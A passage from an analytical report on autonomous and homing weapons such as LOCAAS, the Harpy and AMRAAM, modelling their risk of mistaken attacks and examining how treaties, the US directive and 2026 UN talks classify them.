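LOCAAS might have covered 320 square kilometres if it began searching close to its launch point. Over that area, a mistaken attack is more likely than a correct one. This fits Work's report that officials worried more as the search area expanded.

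The radar figure also depends on the area searched. A seeker can detect a radar's signals from much farther away than a laser can pick out a lorry, so a radar hunter may search far more than 160 square kilometres. At 8,000 square kilometres, a circle about 50 kilometres in radius, x is again 0.8, and the radar hunter would be as likely to make a mistaken attack as the vehicle hunter. Hunting radars carries a lower risk of mistaken attack than hunting vehicles only if users keep the search area small or exclude known civil radars from it.

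Both tables assume that the real target is there, but a mobile launcher is the kind of target most likely to have left. If it has, only a mistaken attack can end the search early, and the chance of one is 1 − e^(−x). Over 160 square kilometres, that chance is 55% for the vehicle hunter and 1.6% for the radar hunter.

### How strict to make the seeker

Engineers set a threshold for how closely an object must match before the seeker treats it as a target. A stricter threshold reduces mistakes but causes the seeker to miss more real targets, as with the limits in an emitter library.

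Kish and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a hypothetical seeker in an area with an average of 25 false objects. When the only aim was to hit the real target, the best threshold gave a 54% chance of a hit and a 32% chance of a mistaken attack. When they capped the chance of a mistaken attack at 20%, the best threshold still gave a 48% chance of a hit. They called limiting mistaken attacks "crucial for making autonomous operation acceptable to the war fighter".

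Kish and colleagues also considered seekers that change their threshold in flight. If planners set no limit on mistaken attacks, a munition gets the most hits by starting with a strict threshold and relaxing it as the search goes on. By the end, it attacks every object it encounters, because an unused munition has no value in the calculation. They called this a "go for broke" tactic. A changing threshold gave at most 3.4% more hits than a fixed one in this example, so a designer who ruled it out would lose few hits.

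Better information about the target made more difference. In another example from Kish and colleagues, the crew knew roughly where the target was, and the munition spiralled outwards from that point. It searched out to ten times the standard deviation of the target's position, far beyond where the target was likely to be. With a fixed threshold and a 20% limit on mistaken attacks, the munition hit its target only 6% of the time. It did much better if the seeker could switch off after searching the likely area, mainly because it then avoided places where it would find only false objects.

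Mistaken attacks are also less likely when there are several real targets. With an average of five targets among 50 false objects, the seeker setting that maximised hits gave a 79% chance of attacking a real target and a 16% chance of a mistaken attack. The risk of a mistaken attack was half that in the first example, despite twice as many false objects. A stricter seeker that misses one tank can still find one of the other four. Weapons that scatter small munitions over an armoured column benefit from this, but LOCAAS did not have this advantage when hunting a single launcher.

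### What the model leaves out

Civilian vehicles gather on roads and in towns, so an average density can hide very different risks. Suppose half of the possible search areas are empty and the other half have one similar vehicle per square kilometre. The average is still 0.5, but the chance of a mistaken attack is zero in the empty areas and 53% in the busy ones. A launcher crew that wants to hide has good reason to choose a busy area.

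In the formulas, flight time matters only because a longer flight covers more ground, but vehicles move, so a weapon circling over one place will also pass over new traffic. If all the vehicles in the area were replaced once during a long wait, the weapon would encounter 160 false objects instead of 80, as if it had searched twice the area.

An enemy can deliberately add false targets. Suppose the radar example includes one decoy that is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and the seeker accepts its signal as reliably as the real radar's. The munition is then as likely to attack the decoy as the radar, and the chance of a mistaken attack rises from 0.9% to about 50%. There may be nobody near the decoy, but the formulas count attacking it as the same kind of mistake as attacking a full bus.

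Several munitions can also make the same error. An average error rate of 1% could mean that the seeker has a 1% chance of mistaking any vehicle for a target, or that it always mistakes one model of lorry that makes up 1% of the traffic. The formulas give the same result for a single munition in both cases, but the difference matters for several munitions, because all of them would attack that model of lorry. In an example by Jacques, the seeker mistakes 5%, 10% or 20% of false objects depending on their type, with an average of 10%. If one munition mistakes an object, the chance that a second will too is 14.5%, because the object probably belongs to a type that is easy to mistake.

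This weakens the safeguard of requiring two munitions to agree before either attacks. If their errors were independent, a 1% error rate would fall to 0.01%. Jacques's simulations assumed independent errors, and in one of them the rule raised the chance of destroying the target from 14% to 38% in an area with many false objects. But two copies of the same seeker that view a lorry from the same side may well both accept it as a target. Jacques recommended sending munitions along different paths so that they view each object from different angles. A further difficulty with a trained model is that its error rate in a new place may be unknown.

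Finally, the formulas count every attack on the real target as a success, even when civilians are next to it, and a better seeker would not reduce the number of such attacks. If 5% of the enemy's radars are beside occupied houses, about 4.5% of sorties in the radar example would strike a radar next to a home, five times as many as would attack the wrong object.

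## The rules under which these weapons were classified

The rules that governments have applied to homing weapons depend on facts such as whether a weapon becomes harmless after it misses, whether its users can aim it at a military target, and who picks the target. None of the rules limits the chance of a mistaken attack or the area a seeker may search. They give different results for Javelin, which locks on before launch; AMRAAM, which can lock on after launch; and the Harpy, whose crew chooses only an area and a set of radar signals.

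### Torpedoes that miss

The oldest of these rules is in the 1907 Hague convention on naval mines, which predates homing torpedoes by decades. Its first article also forbids torpedoes "which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark". Torpedoes of that period ran straight ahead, and one that missed could drift with a live warhead until another ship struck it. The same article requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it. The delegates accepted weapons that nobody could control, provided the danger did not last.

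Homing makes "missed their mark" hard to interpret. A torpedo like Fido can lose a submarine, circle, and attack again, so it is unclear whether it has missed after the first pass or only when its battery runs out. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of naval law that lawyers and naval officers published in 1994, instead requires torpedoes to sink or otherwise become harmless once they have completed their run, which lets a homing torpedo keep searching until then. The manual is not legally binding, but it shows that specialists adapted the rule to seekers rather than treating them as a breach of it.

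The 1907 rule covers only torpedoes. If states had extended its original wording to missiles, the Javelin would have passed, because a Javelin that loses its target hits the ground within seconds. An AMRAAM would usually have passed too, since its flight is short. The Exocets that hit *Atlantic Conveyor* would probably have failed, because they seem to have flown through a cloud of chaff and then searched again. The Harpy would have failed more clearly, since it goes back to waiting after a radar shuts down and may stay dangerous for hours. It could still meet the San Remo test by destroying itself at the end of its flight.

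States never made that extension. The San Remo Manual only repeats that users of missiles, including those fired over the horizon, must follow the ordinary rules on telling military targets from civilian ones.

### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The Red Cross commentary on the protocol limits this check to the weapon's normal, expected use, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

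One reason to reject a weapon is that its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective. A Javelin passes easily because the gunner directs it at a vehicle on the screen. An AMRAAM passes if pilots fire it at an aircraft they have been tracking, as its designers expect. The Harpy is harder to judge. A reviewer could approve it because air-defence radars are military equipment and the crew can restrict which signals it attacks and in what area. Another reviewer could object that the crew does not know which radar it will attack or what is next to that radar.

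The words "in some or all circumstances" allow reviewers to approve a weapon with conditions. Approval for the Harpy NG, for example, might require signal libraries and search areas that exclude civil radars. To set such conditions well, reviewers need to know the seeker's error rate and how many objects resembling the target are in the area where commanders will use the weapon.

Article 36 also binds only some of the relevant states. Of the five countries that Watts and Bode list as Harpy users, China and South Korea belong to the protocol, but Israel, India and Turkey do not. The United States does not belong either, though it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Governments rarely publish reviews, and no public review of the Harpy is known. The weapon's long service suggests that its users consider it lawful, but outsiders cannot check their reasoning.

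### Sensor-fuzed weapons

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Such weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill people years later. The convention exempts a munition that avoids these effects by meeting five conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
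- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".
- Each can destroy itself electronically.
- Each also has an electronic feature that disables it, for example when its battery runs out.

The exemption covers some sensor-fuzed weapons, whose submunitions search for a target as they fall. Two artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, qualify. The gun crew fires the shell at the reported position of armoured vehicles, and the shell releases two submunitions above that point. They spin as they descend, so their sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. If a submunition's readings match an armoured vehicle, it fires a metal slug down into the vehicle's roof. If it finds no match, it destroys itself.

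As in a LOCAAS search, the crew chooses where to look and the sensor selects the vehicle. But a BONUS submunition searches only about 32,000 square metres, a circle roughly 100 metres in radius, while the earlier LOCAAS example used 160 square kilometres, 5,000 times as much. With the same illustrative density of 0.5 similar vehicles per square kilometre, only about one BONUS search in 60 would have such a vehicle within reach. This advantage of a smaller search area shrinks if civilian lorries are mixed in with the column.

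However, the five conditions do not limit the search area or the rate of recognition errors. A submunition that mistook half the buses it detected for tanks could still meet all five. The American CBU-105 carries 40 small warheads that each look for one vehicle, as the exemption requires, but it fails two other conditions because it has too many warheads and each weighs less than four kilograms. The convention would therefore forbid the CBU-105 to a member state, but the United States has not joined.

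Javelin, AMRAAM and the Harpy carry no submunitions, so the convention does not apply to them. It still matters to their history, because the states that negotiated a humanitarian treaty treated a sensor that picks its own target as a reason to exempt a weapon. They were comparing such weapons with bomblets that explode wherever they land, which is a low standard. The exemption does not settle whether a weapon may search for hours, and users of exempt shells must still obey the rest of the law of war.

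### Seekers under the US directive

Unlike the treaties above, the US Department of Defense directive uses the word "autonomous", and it divides weapons according to who selected the target. Its two definitions overlap because it defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous ones by what people intend them to do. An AMRAAM fits both. The pilot intends it for one aircraft, but if two are within the seeker's view when it switches on, the missile can attack either.

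The directive classifies fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch homing munitions as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker activates, the only targets in its acquisition basket are those an operator has selected.

This makes the class of a missile depend partly on how its users behave. A navy could meet the test by having crews check the area for shipping, fire from shorter range, and delay activating the seeker until the missile is near the target. But "maximize" sets no minimum. The missile in the earlier example, fired from 100 kilometres without updates, had only a 29% chance of finding no neutral ship in the area where the target might be, yet it could still qualify if the crew had done everything the procedures allowed. The classification would not rule out that shot, though the directive's separate requirement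 for appropriate human judgment might.

The Harpy cannot qualify this way because nobody has selected a particular radar for the procedures to isolate. The procedures can still keep civil and friendly radars out of its search area.

| Weapon and use | What the operator selects | Likely class under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Javelin | One vehicle | Semi-autonomous |
| AMRAAM fired at a tracked aircraft | One aircraft | Semi-autonomous, with suitable procedures |
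| Sensor-fuzed shell fired at a column | One group of vehicles | Semi-autonomous |
| HARM fired at a known radar | One radar | Semi-autonomous |
| HARM fired towards whatever transmits | A class of signals and an area | Probably autonomous |
| Original Harpy | A class of signals and an area | Autonomous |
| Harop with an operator choosing from video | One object | Semi-autonomous |

The two HARM entries are open to interpretation because the directive classifies weapon systems, not individual shots. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from the special approval process only if it has no mode designed to work autonomously. A Mini Harpy with such a mode would need approval even if crews planned to choose every target themselves.

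The US Defense Department allows autonomous weapons, but two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve each one before formal development begins and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement for an urgent military need. Systems that defend crewed bases or ships under human supervision are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover weapons sent out to hunt radars. If the US Army bought the autonomous Harpy that Palladyne AI now offers, these officials would normally have to approve it first.

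Designers must also ensure that a weapon completes its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input from an operator. The original Harpy has no link for that input, so it would have to end its mission by itself. When the 2012 edition appeared, the Federation of American Scientists noted that it listed "communications degradation" among the causes of unintended attacks.

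According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the presidential memorandum that ordered an update of the directive also requires annual reviews afterward. No update is publicly known yet. CSIS wants the update to treat a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If the department agreed, it would have to classify a missile together with the radar and software that chose its target. This would not affect a Javelin, but a homing missile fired at a target picked by software could change class even if its seeker stayed the same.

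### National definitions with a higher bar

Other governments defined autonomy so strictly that neither the Harpy nor any other weapon in service qualified. British military doctrine of 2011 applied the term only to systems that understand higher-level intent, and described them as, in effect, self-aware. The 2017 version dropped self-awareness but still required an understanding of intent. It classed systems that follow programmed rules as "automated", which covers both the Harpy, which compares radar pulses with a library, and the original Brimstone, which looks for vehicles with its radar. Britain could therefore say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not plan to develop any.

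A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition was out of step with those of most other governments. Britain's 2022 policy on military artificial intelligence opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", rather than setting a threshold of machine understanding. That description could apply to a Harpy, but the policy leaves open whether choosing an area and a signal library is enough involvement.

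China listed five characteristics in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. The weapon had to be lethal, act without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, attack regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. An original Harpy has the first two, and its crew cannot recall it, but it attacks only radars whose signals people have stored, and it does not learn. In 2022 China used a similar list to describe unacceptable weapons and added a category of acceptable ones, which people can suspend at any time. The original Harpy fits neither category. A Harpy with a data link, such as those China reportedly ordered, might count as acceptable if the link lets the operator stop it.

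Germany said at the same talks in 2018 that the ability to learn and develop self-awareness was necessary for autonomy. No missile came close to meeting that standard, and neither would a drone whose designers trained its recognition software and froze it before deployment.

The British, Chinese and German definitions depended mainly on how sophisticated the machine's behaviour was, whereas the definition in the US directive depends on whether a person selected the target. A very simple weapon can choose a target by itself, so the Harpy meets the American definition but not the others. The American test is more useful for someone worried about mistaken attacks, because a radar or ship within reach of a seeker is in no less danger if the seeker is primitive.

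### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

Countries discussed a shared definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reported that international forums still had no agreed definition. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts, which works by consensus, agreed on a characterisation of these systems on 4 September 2026.

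An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covered weapons "that can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon was not excluded just because a person had set the parameters of its targets. The draft therefore clearly covered the Harpy. It could also have covered an AMRAAM that finds an aircraft after launch, since it had no exception for targets a person had already chosen.

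By the final session, the draft's characterisation excluded a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or specific group of targets". Italy read out this exclusion on 31 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-made transcript. Turkey said it could accept changes to the paragraph only if the exclusion was kept in full. France similarly said that the text does not cover a system if a human does the targeting.

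How specific a group must be matters as much here as in the American directive. Norway gave examples the next day, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group, because the tanks share a place and time. Three chosen fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be, and neither would "enemy vehicles" in general. By this reading, tanks that scattered after a commander saw them, as in Just Security's drone swarm example, might no longer form a group that the commander had selected. But this was Norway's own understanding, which other states did not have to share.

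The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, gave a more authoritative interpretation on 4 September, hours before the report's adoption. In the United Nations transcript, he described a specific group as one that the personnel had determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A category from which the system itself picks objects is not such a group. He also said that the words "is capable of" determine the characterisation, and that the experts had declined to base it on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

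On this interpretation, a Javelin is outside the characterisation because the gunner has determined which vehicle to attack. An AMRAAM is outside it when the pilot has determined which aircraft to attack, and so is a sensor-fuzed shell fired at an identified column. The Harpy is inside it because "radars of this type" is the sort of category the chair described. Its makers designed it to destroy equipment, but the December draft had already specified that using a weapon to damage objects does not exclude it.

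The result resembles the American classification, but the US directive requires procedures to keep unselected targets out of the basket. The UN exclusion, as Italy read it, required only that people determine the target. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM at a chosen aircraft near a busy air route would meet that requirement without taking any precaution against hitting an airliner, though other rules would still forbid a reckless shot.

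### Older weapons in the UN debate

On 31 August and 1 September, delegates considered a further condition, that a person determine the moment of engagement as well as the target, which could have brought some older weapons into the characterisation. China objected that passively activated weapons had existed since the First World War and that their operators could not know the exact moment of engagement in advance. It warned that the change would bring in many non-autonomous weapons. China did not name any, but naval mines are an obvious example.

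Israel, which makes the Harpy, argued that the essential question was "who determines the target", because that person has already made the critical judgment. This argument supports leaving out fire-and-forget missiles, whose operators know the target but not the exact moment of impact, but it does not support leaving out the original Harpy, whose crew knows neither. Britain proposed referring to the circumstances of the engagement, and the United States proposed referring to the timing of the attack. Singapore replied that nobody can fully determine circumstances, because the weather may change or the enemy may react, and suggested requiring personnel to take the anticipated circumstances into account.

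Singapore's proposal came closer to addressing the real source of risk, because it would have made crews consider how the target's surroundings might change during a long flight.

Delegates also disagreed about the phrase "lethal force". Israel and Japan supported adding it, while Norway and Canada preferred "force" alone. Belgium feared that "lethal force" would exclude some weapons. The wording matters for weapons that attack radars because a user might claim that the aim was to destroy an antenna, not to kill its crew. The chair's statement about capability makes that claim hard to defend.

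Turkey, which Watts and Bode list as a Harpy user, worried that one draft measure would apply throughout a system's life and so restrict weapons that need limited autonomy to complete a mission when communications fail, for example because of jamming. On 4 September it said for the record that references to control should not require constant direct control in every phase of use. It also insisted that each state review weapons according to its own obligations, since Turkey is not bound by Article 36. Varella (2026), writing in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* for a group that campaigns for a treaty, reported that the United States had objected to the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

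Meeting the characterisation does not make a weapon illegal, as France stressed on 31 August. The December draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and some means of deactivation or self-destruction. A Harpy crew can set the first three limits, and the weapon can make only one attack. Even a Harpy without a link could have met the last recommendation, since the draft accepted self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation. The recommendation to ensure that users could adequately anticipate the weapon's effects would have been harder to meet, because those effects depend on what transmits in the area after launch.

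The draft also recommended reviewing changes to a weapon in service if they significantly affected how it identifies targets, but it did not say how large a change had to be. A new emitter library could qualify because it changes which radars the weapon will attack, even though the hardware stays the same. Armed forces may have to update libraries quickly when an enemy's signals change, so a full legal review each time would be hard to sustain.

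These recommendations are a less certain guide to the September agreement than the chair's statement. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before the agreement was adopted. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, 128 countries agreed.

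Britain, China and Germany all took part in the consensus. None had to renounce its earlier definition, and the agreed elements leave the terms of any future instrument open. But a characterisation based on who determines the target gives little support to the claim that a weapon must learn or understand intent to count as autonomous.

### The November conference

The experts recommended that the convention's review conference endorse their elements and decide on further work. The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on Saturday 21 November. Anews reported that it gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form. The mandate allows a binding protocol but does not require one.

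Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that the conference chose the verb "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law was sufficient and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once.

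Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The conference president said the next two years would clarify which weapons states could prohibit and which they could regulate. All five listed Harpy users belong to the convention, and under its consensus rule any of them could block a text prohibiting the weapon.

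## Competing explanations of why they were accepted

Armed forces had used homing weapons for decades before governments wrote most of these definitions, so the definitions can't explain why states accepted the weapons in the first place. Four other reasons would justify accepting them:

- A person chose the target, or the group it belongs to.
- The weapon reacts only to a narrow and stable target profile.
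- It searches a small area for a short time.
- Its targets are military objectives by nature, meaning that their intrinsic character is military, as with a tank or an air-defence radar.

Even if governments had good reasons to accept these weapons, they may have accepted them for other reasons or without much thought. Bode and Watts argue that armed forces bought and used the weapons first, and that their practices became the standard without open debate.

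### A person chose the target

Two of the seven principles Work proposed to the Pentagon in 2021 rely on human choice. Under the fifth, once a person starts a sequence of actions meant to end in lethal force, a weapon may complete it "without further human oversight". The weapon may detect, classify and attack targets or specific groups of targets that operators have designated, within authorised limits of area and time. Under the sixth, people have exercised enough judgement if the weapon's selection of a target is tied directly to "a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack", and keeping a person in or on the loop is then optional.

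The sixth principle is easier to meet. A Harpy crew deliberately decides to attack air defences in an area, though it designates no particular radar. Another of Work's principles covers decisions to activate weapons of this kind, so he evidently wants to allow them. He also asks that whoever authorises an attack know enough about the weapon, the intended target and the surroundings, including any civilians. A Javelin gunner can learn much of this by looking through the sight, but a Harpy crew would need the same knowledge about every radar that might transmit over several hours.

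Work also warns, on practical grounds, that if commanders had to be able to stop a weapon at every step, they might turn to less precise, unguided weapons. Half the bombs that US aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet, about a kilometre, from their targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), by contrast, argued in a position paper that autonomous weapons reduce precision, because their users know less about what the weapon will strike, and when and where.

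Work and the ICRC mean different things by precision. A seeker makes a weapon more likely to hit the object it is tracking, but a seeker that also searches for targets leaves the crew less sure which object it will track. Work's bombing figures therefore support the case for the Javelin better than the case for the Harpy.

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that the American category of semi-autonomous weapons includes some that in practice choose their own targets. For example, if a Harpoon fired over the horizon detects three ships on its radar, it has to select one, whatever the crew intended.

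A defender of the category can reply that people have always chosen one target and sometimes hit another. Work uses a footnote to answer a related objection from some readers of the US directive, who think a weapon can't be semi-autonomous if it picks out individual vehicles within a group. He replies that the directive expressly lets operators select a group, after which the weapon may destroy any target in it. That is a fair reading of the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy draws the line in the right place.

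In 2021 the ICRC counted certain anti-ship missiles among the autonomous weapons already in service. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes from this category weapons whose only autonomy is in functions such as navigation or locking on to a target that someone has already defined. That exclusion clearly covers a Javelin, but it is less clear whether it covers a Harpoon that has to find its target among several ships.

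Gubrud's criticism is strongest for long-range shots. In the earlier example, a crew firing from 20 kilometres has very nearly chosen what the missile will hit, while a crew firing from 100 kilometres without updates has chosen a patch of sea and hopes the missile finds the right ship.

### The weapon reacts only to a narrow target profile

Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapon reviews, proposed basing new rules on target profiles. Moyes (2019) explains in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy* that any system that finds and strikes targets by itself needs such a profile. In Article 36's podcast *Target profiles and labels*, he adds that a profile is only a pattern of information, not the thing it represents. He calls weight, which sets off many landmines, a very crude way to tell things apart.

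A narrow target profile is a reason to accept a weapon because its users can work out beforehand what would trigger it, though they also have to consider things they don't want to attack. Bode and Watts quote Article 36's view that operators must understand what will fall within a profile, including "both intended and unintended objects of attack".

Article 36 was arguing for regulation, not defending existing weapons. Article 36 (2019) warned that even with a good profile, there is a "window of uncertainty" about the effects of an attack, because no commander has set its exact time and place.

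The Harpy's target profile is narrow for radars that guide missiles and broader for search radars, whose signals overlap with civil ones. The Harpoon's is much cruder, at least in the version that steered into the freighter *Jagvivek*. The Javelin hardly needs a profile, because the gunner has already identified the target.

CAPTOR, an American mine that entered service in 1979, shows how a narrow target profile can compensate for a long wait. It was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep ocean floor, with a sonar that ignored surface ships and listened for submarines. In a war, it would have released the torpedo at a Soviet submarine without anyone's approval. An anchored mine can wait far longer than any missile can fly, yet Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines would have known where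 the minefields were. A submarine from a neutral country would have had less protection.

### It searches a small area for a short time

In 2021 the ICRC gave the fullest account of how armed forces limit their autonomous weapons. It reported that armed forces generally used these weapons against military objects such as incoming missiles, ships, radars and tanks. Most of the weapons operated autonomously only for short periods, and many were fixed in place. Users mostly activated them where there were no civilians, or kept civilians out with barriers and warnings. An operator supervised almost all of them in real time and could intervene.

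Limits on how long and where a weapon can operate help users know what is in the area when they launch an attack, and leave less time for that to change. The ICRC thought military, legal and ethical considerations had all contributed to these limits.

This account fits an automatic gun on a warship much better than the Harpy. The gun protects one ship from incoming missiles, and a sailor can switch it off. An original Harpy can spend hours over enemy territory with nobody able to stop it. The ICRC did list loitering weapons used against radars among existing autonomous weapons, but its account describes most of those weapons, and the Harpy is an exception in how long it operates, how much area it covers and whether anyone supervises it. By 2026 the ICRC was citing "offensive" loitering munitions as part of a trend that could erode the existing limits.

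The ICRC's 2026 paper also makes long searches hard to justify. It treats an attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon, much as the rules on mines apply from the moment someone lays one. At that point users must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it. Like Work, and unlike Sari, the ICRC places the decisive human judgement before launch. But Work requires only a deliberate decision to make a lawful attack, while the ICRC thinks people can judge so many possible strikes in advance only if they strictly limit the weapon's targets and surroundings.

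Suppose twelve enemy radars could trigger a Harpy, and each has a 95% chance of staying clear of civilians while it flies. If these chances are independent, all twelve will stay clear with probability 0.95¹², or about 54%. The Harpy will attack only one of them, so the chance that it strikes a radar with civilians nearby is still 5%. A commander might accept that risk, as commanders do with artillery. But under the ICRC's test, the crew has to consider all twelve sites, and each additional radar adds to the work. The crew needn't guarantee that all twelve will stay clear, because the ICRC asks users to allow only for reasonably foreseeable changes.

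### The target is military by nature

A lawful military target must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. Some objects meet this test only for a while. A hotel can be a lawful target while soldiers are staying in it, and a bridge when enemy forces are about to cross it, but both may lose that status before a weapon arrives. A tank or a missile-guidance radar is much less likely to lose its status in that time.

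For this reason, the ICRC wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. It adds that sensors can usually tell these from civilian objects more easily. A weapon that recognises a type of military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks used by soldiers may well attack trucks carrying civilians to safety.

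This reason doesn't address who owns the target. The American Patriot radar near Najaf was as military as any Iraqi one. A radar's military nature also doesn't guarantee that an attack still makes sense when the weapon arrives. If a ceasefire began three hours into an original Harpy's flight, any radar still transmitting would be military, but the Harpy's crew could not call off the attack.

### How the Javelin, Harpoon and Harpy compare

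| Reason | Javelin | Harpoon | Original Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person chose the target | Yes, on the screen | Usually one ship, but the missile may find another | No, only a class of signals and an area |
| Narrow, stable profile | Hardly needed, since it tracks one stored image | Weak, since it may accept a merchant ship | Good for guidance radars, weaker for search radars |
| Small area and short time | Yes, it doesn't search and flies for seconds | A flight of minutes, with an area that depends on range and updates | No, it can search widely for hours |
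| Military by nature | Often, but the gunner may lawfully choose other targets | Yes if it finds a warship | Yes if the radar belongs to air defences |

Human choice alone would make the Javelin acceptable, and its short flight adds to the case. Harpoon's acceptability depends on both human choice and a short flight. If another ship enters the area or the firing crew has misjudged what is there, the seeker does little to stop the missile from hitting the wrong ship, as happened to *Jagvivek*.

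The Harpy's crew doesn't choose individual targets, and its long flight makes the time and area of an attack hard to limit. The case for accepting it therefore depends on its narrow target profile and the military nature of its targets. The second reason depends on the first, because it only matters that air-defence radars are military if nothing else fits the profile. If a civil radar matches the Harpy's library of radar signals, the original model has no other safeguard unless its crew has kept it out of the area.

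A crew could improve the case by confining the Harpy to a small area the crew has studied. But that would make the weapon less useful for its purpose, which is to find radars whose positions nobody knows.

### A radar on a civilian building

One objection, associated with the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, is that the Harpy can't tell a radar at an air-defence battery from one on a civilian building. This is true of the original weapon, and a more precise library of radar signals would not help, because a given radar emits the same signal on a roof as in a field.

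One reply is that an air-defence radar on the roof of a school is still a military radar. An attack on it could be lawful in some circumstances, depending on proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. But somebody has to weigh the harm against the advantage, and the crew of an original Harpy doesn't know which radar the weapon will attack, so the crew can only make that judgement for the area as a whole.

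The crew can also keep the weapon away from towns. This is a better reply because it addresses the buildings themselves, and mobile missile batteries seldom operate from rooftops. But the batteries do park beside houses, and an enemy who knows that towns are off limits has a reason to move radars into them.

A defender might add that other weapons have the same weakness, since the F-16 pilot near Najaf could not see what was around the radar either. The ICRC rejects comparisons between people and machines, and instead compares people attacking targets they have chosen with people using weapons against targets they have not chosen. On that comparison, a pilot who fires a HARM at a radar knows at least its direction and rough position and can decline to shoot towards a city, while a Harpy crew has to decide before it knows either.

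The camera on the Mini Harpy meets the objection more directly, if an operator uses it before each attack. Adding it also amounts to admitting that the original seeker provides too little information for some attacks. Sharkey's objection is the most serious one against the Harpy, because the two reasons in the weapon's favour, its narrow target profile and its military target, don't address the danger to people living next to the radar.

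### Did armed forces set the standard by using the weapons?

Bode and Watts are less persuaded by such justifications. They argue that decades of adding sensor-based targeting to weapons have already reduced people's control over individual attacks. In their view, armed forces have thereby set precedents for an "acceptable" degree of control that "have neither been openly acknowledged nor scrutinised".

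Their study catalogues 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired. It also examines how armed forces used such weapons in the Libyan civil war up to 2020, the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and the war in Ukraine since February 2022. Bode and Watts focused on where and for how long a weapon might strike, and on how people supervised it. They paid less attention to technical design and rules of engagement because open sources contain too little about either.

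In their account, a standard can form without anyone proposing it. Engineers automate part of an attack, and armed forces buy the weapon because it is useful. Diplomats later discuss autonomous weapons as a future problem. If they mention the ones already in service, they cite them as examples of good practice. In an article for an ICRC blog, Bode and Watts object that existing practice can equally show what states should prohibit.

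The dates support the explanation that these weapons were accepted because they predated the debate over autonomous weapons. IAI first tested the Harpy in 1989. The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, and states began discussing them at the UN in 2014. Buyers therefore had about two decades to acquire the Harpy before the public debate began in earnest.

They also found that designers had moved away from radars. Of the 24 munitions, 14 had target profiles for attacking people, and makers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. Unlike radars, people are not military by nature, since a soldier who surrenders or is wounded becomes protected at once. If narrow profiles and military targets had been firm conditions for acceptance, these munitions should have met more resistance.

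However, makers advertise most of these munitions with a person in the loop. That fits the four reasons quite well, because people took over the choice of target where targets became harder to recognise and could change status. If the Harpy had set the standard for later weapons, more of them should have lacked an operator. As with the Harop, though, designers may have had no alternative to using one.

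Bode and Watts would answer that an operator's approval can become a formality. Soldiers under fire may trust the machine's suggestions, or know too little about the scene to doubt them. Some weapons may also be able to attack without approval if their users allow it. The head of AeroVironment said the technology for a fully autonomous mission by its Switchblade munitions "pretty much exists today". The operator's role could therefore shrink without a visible change to the weapon.

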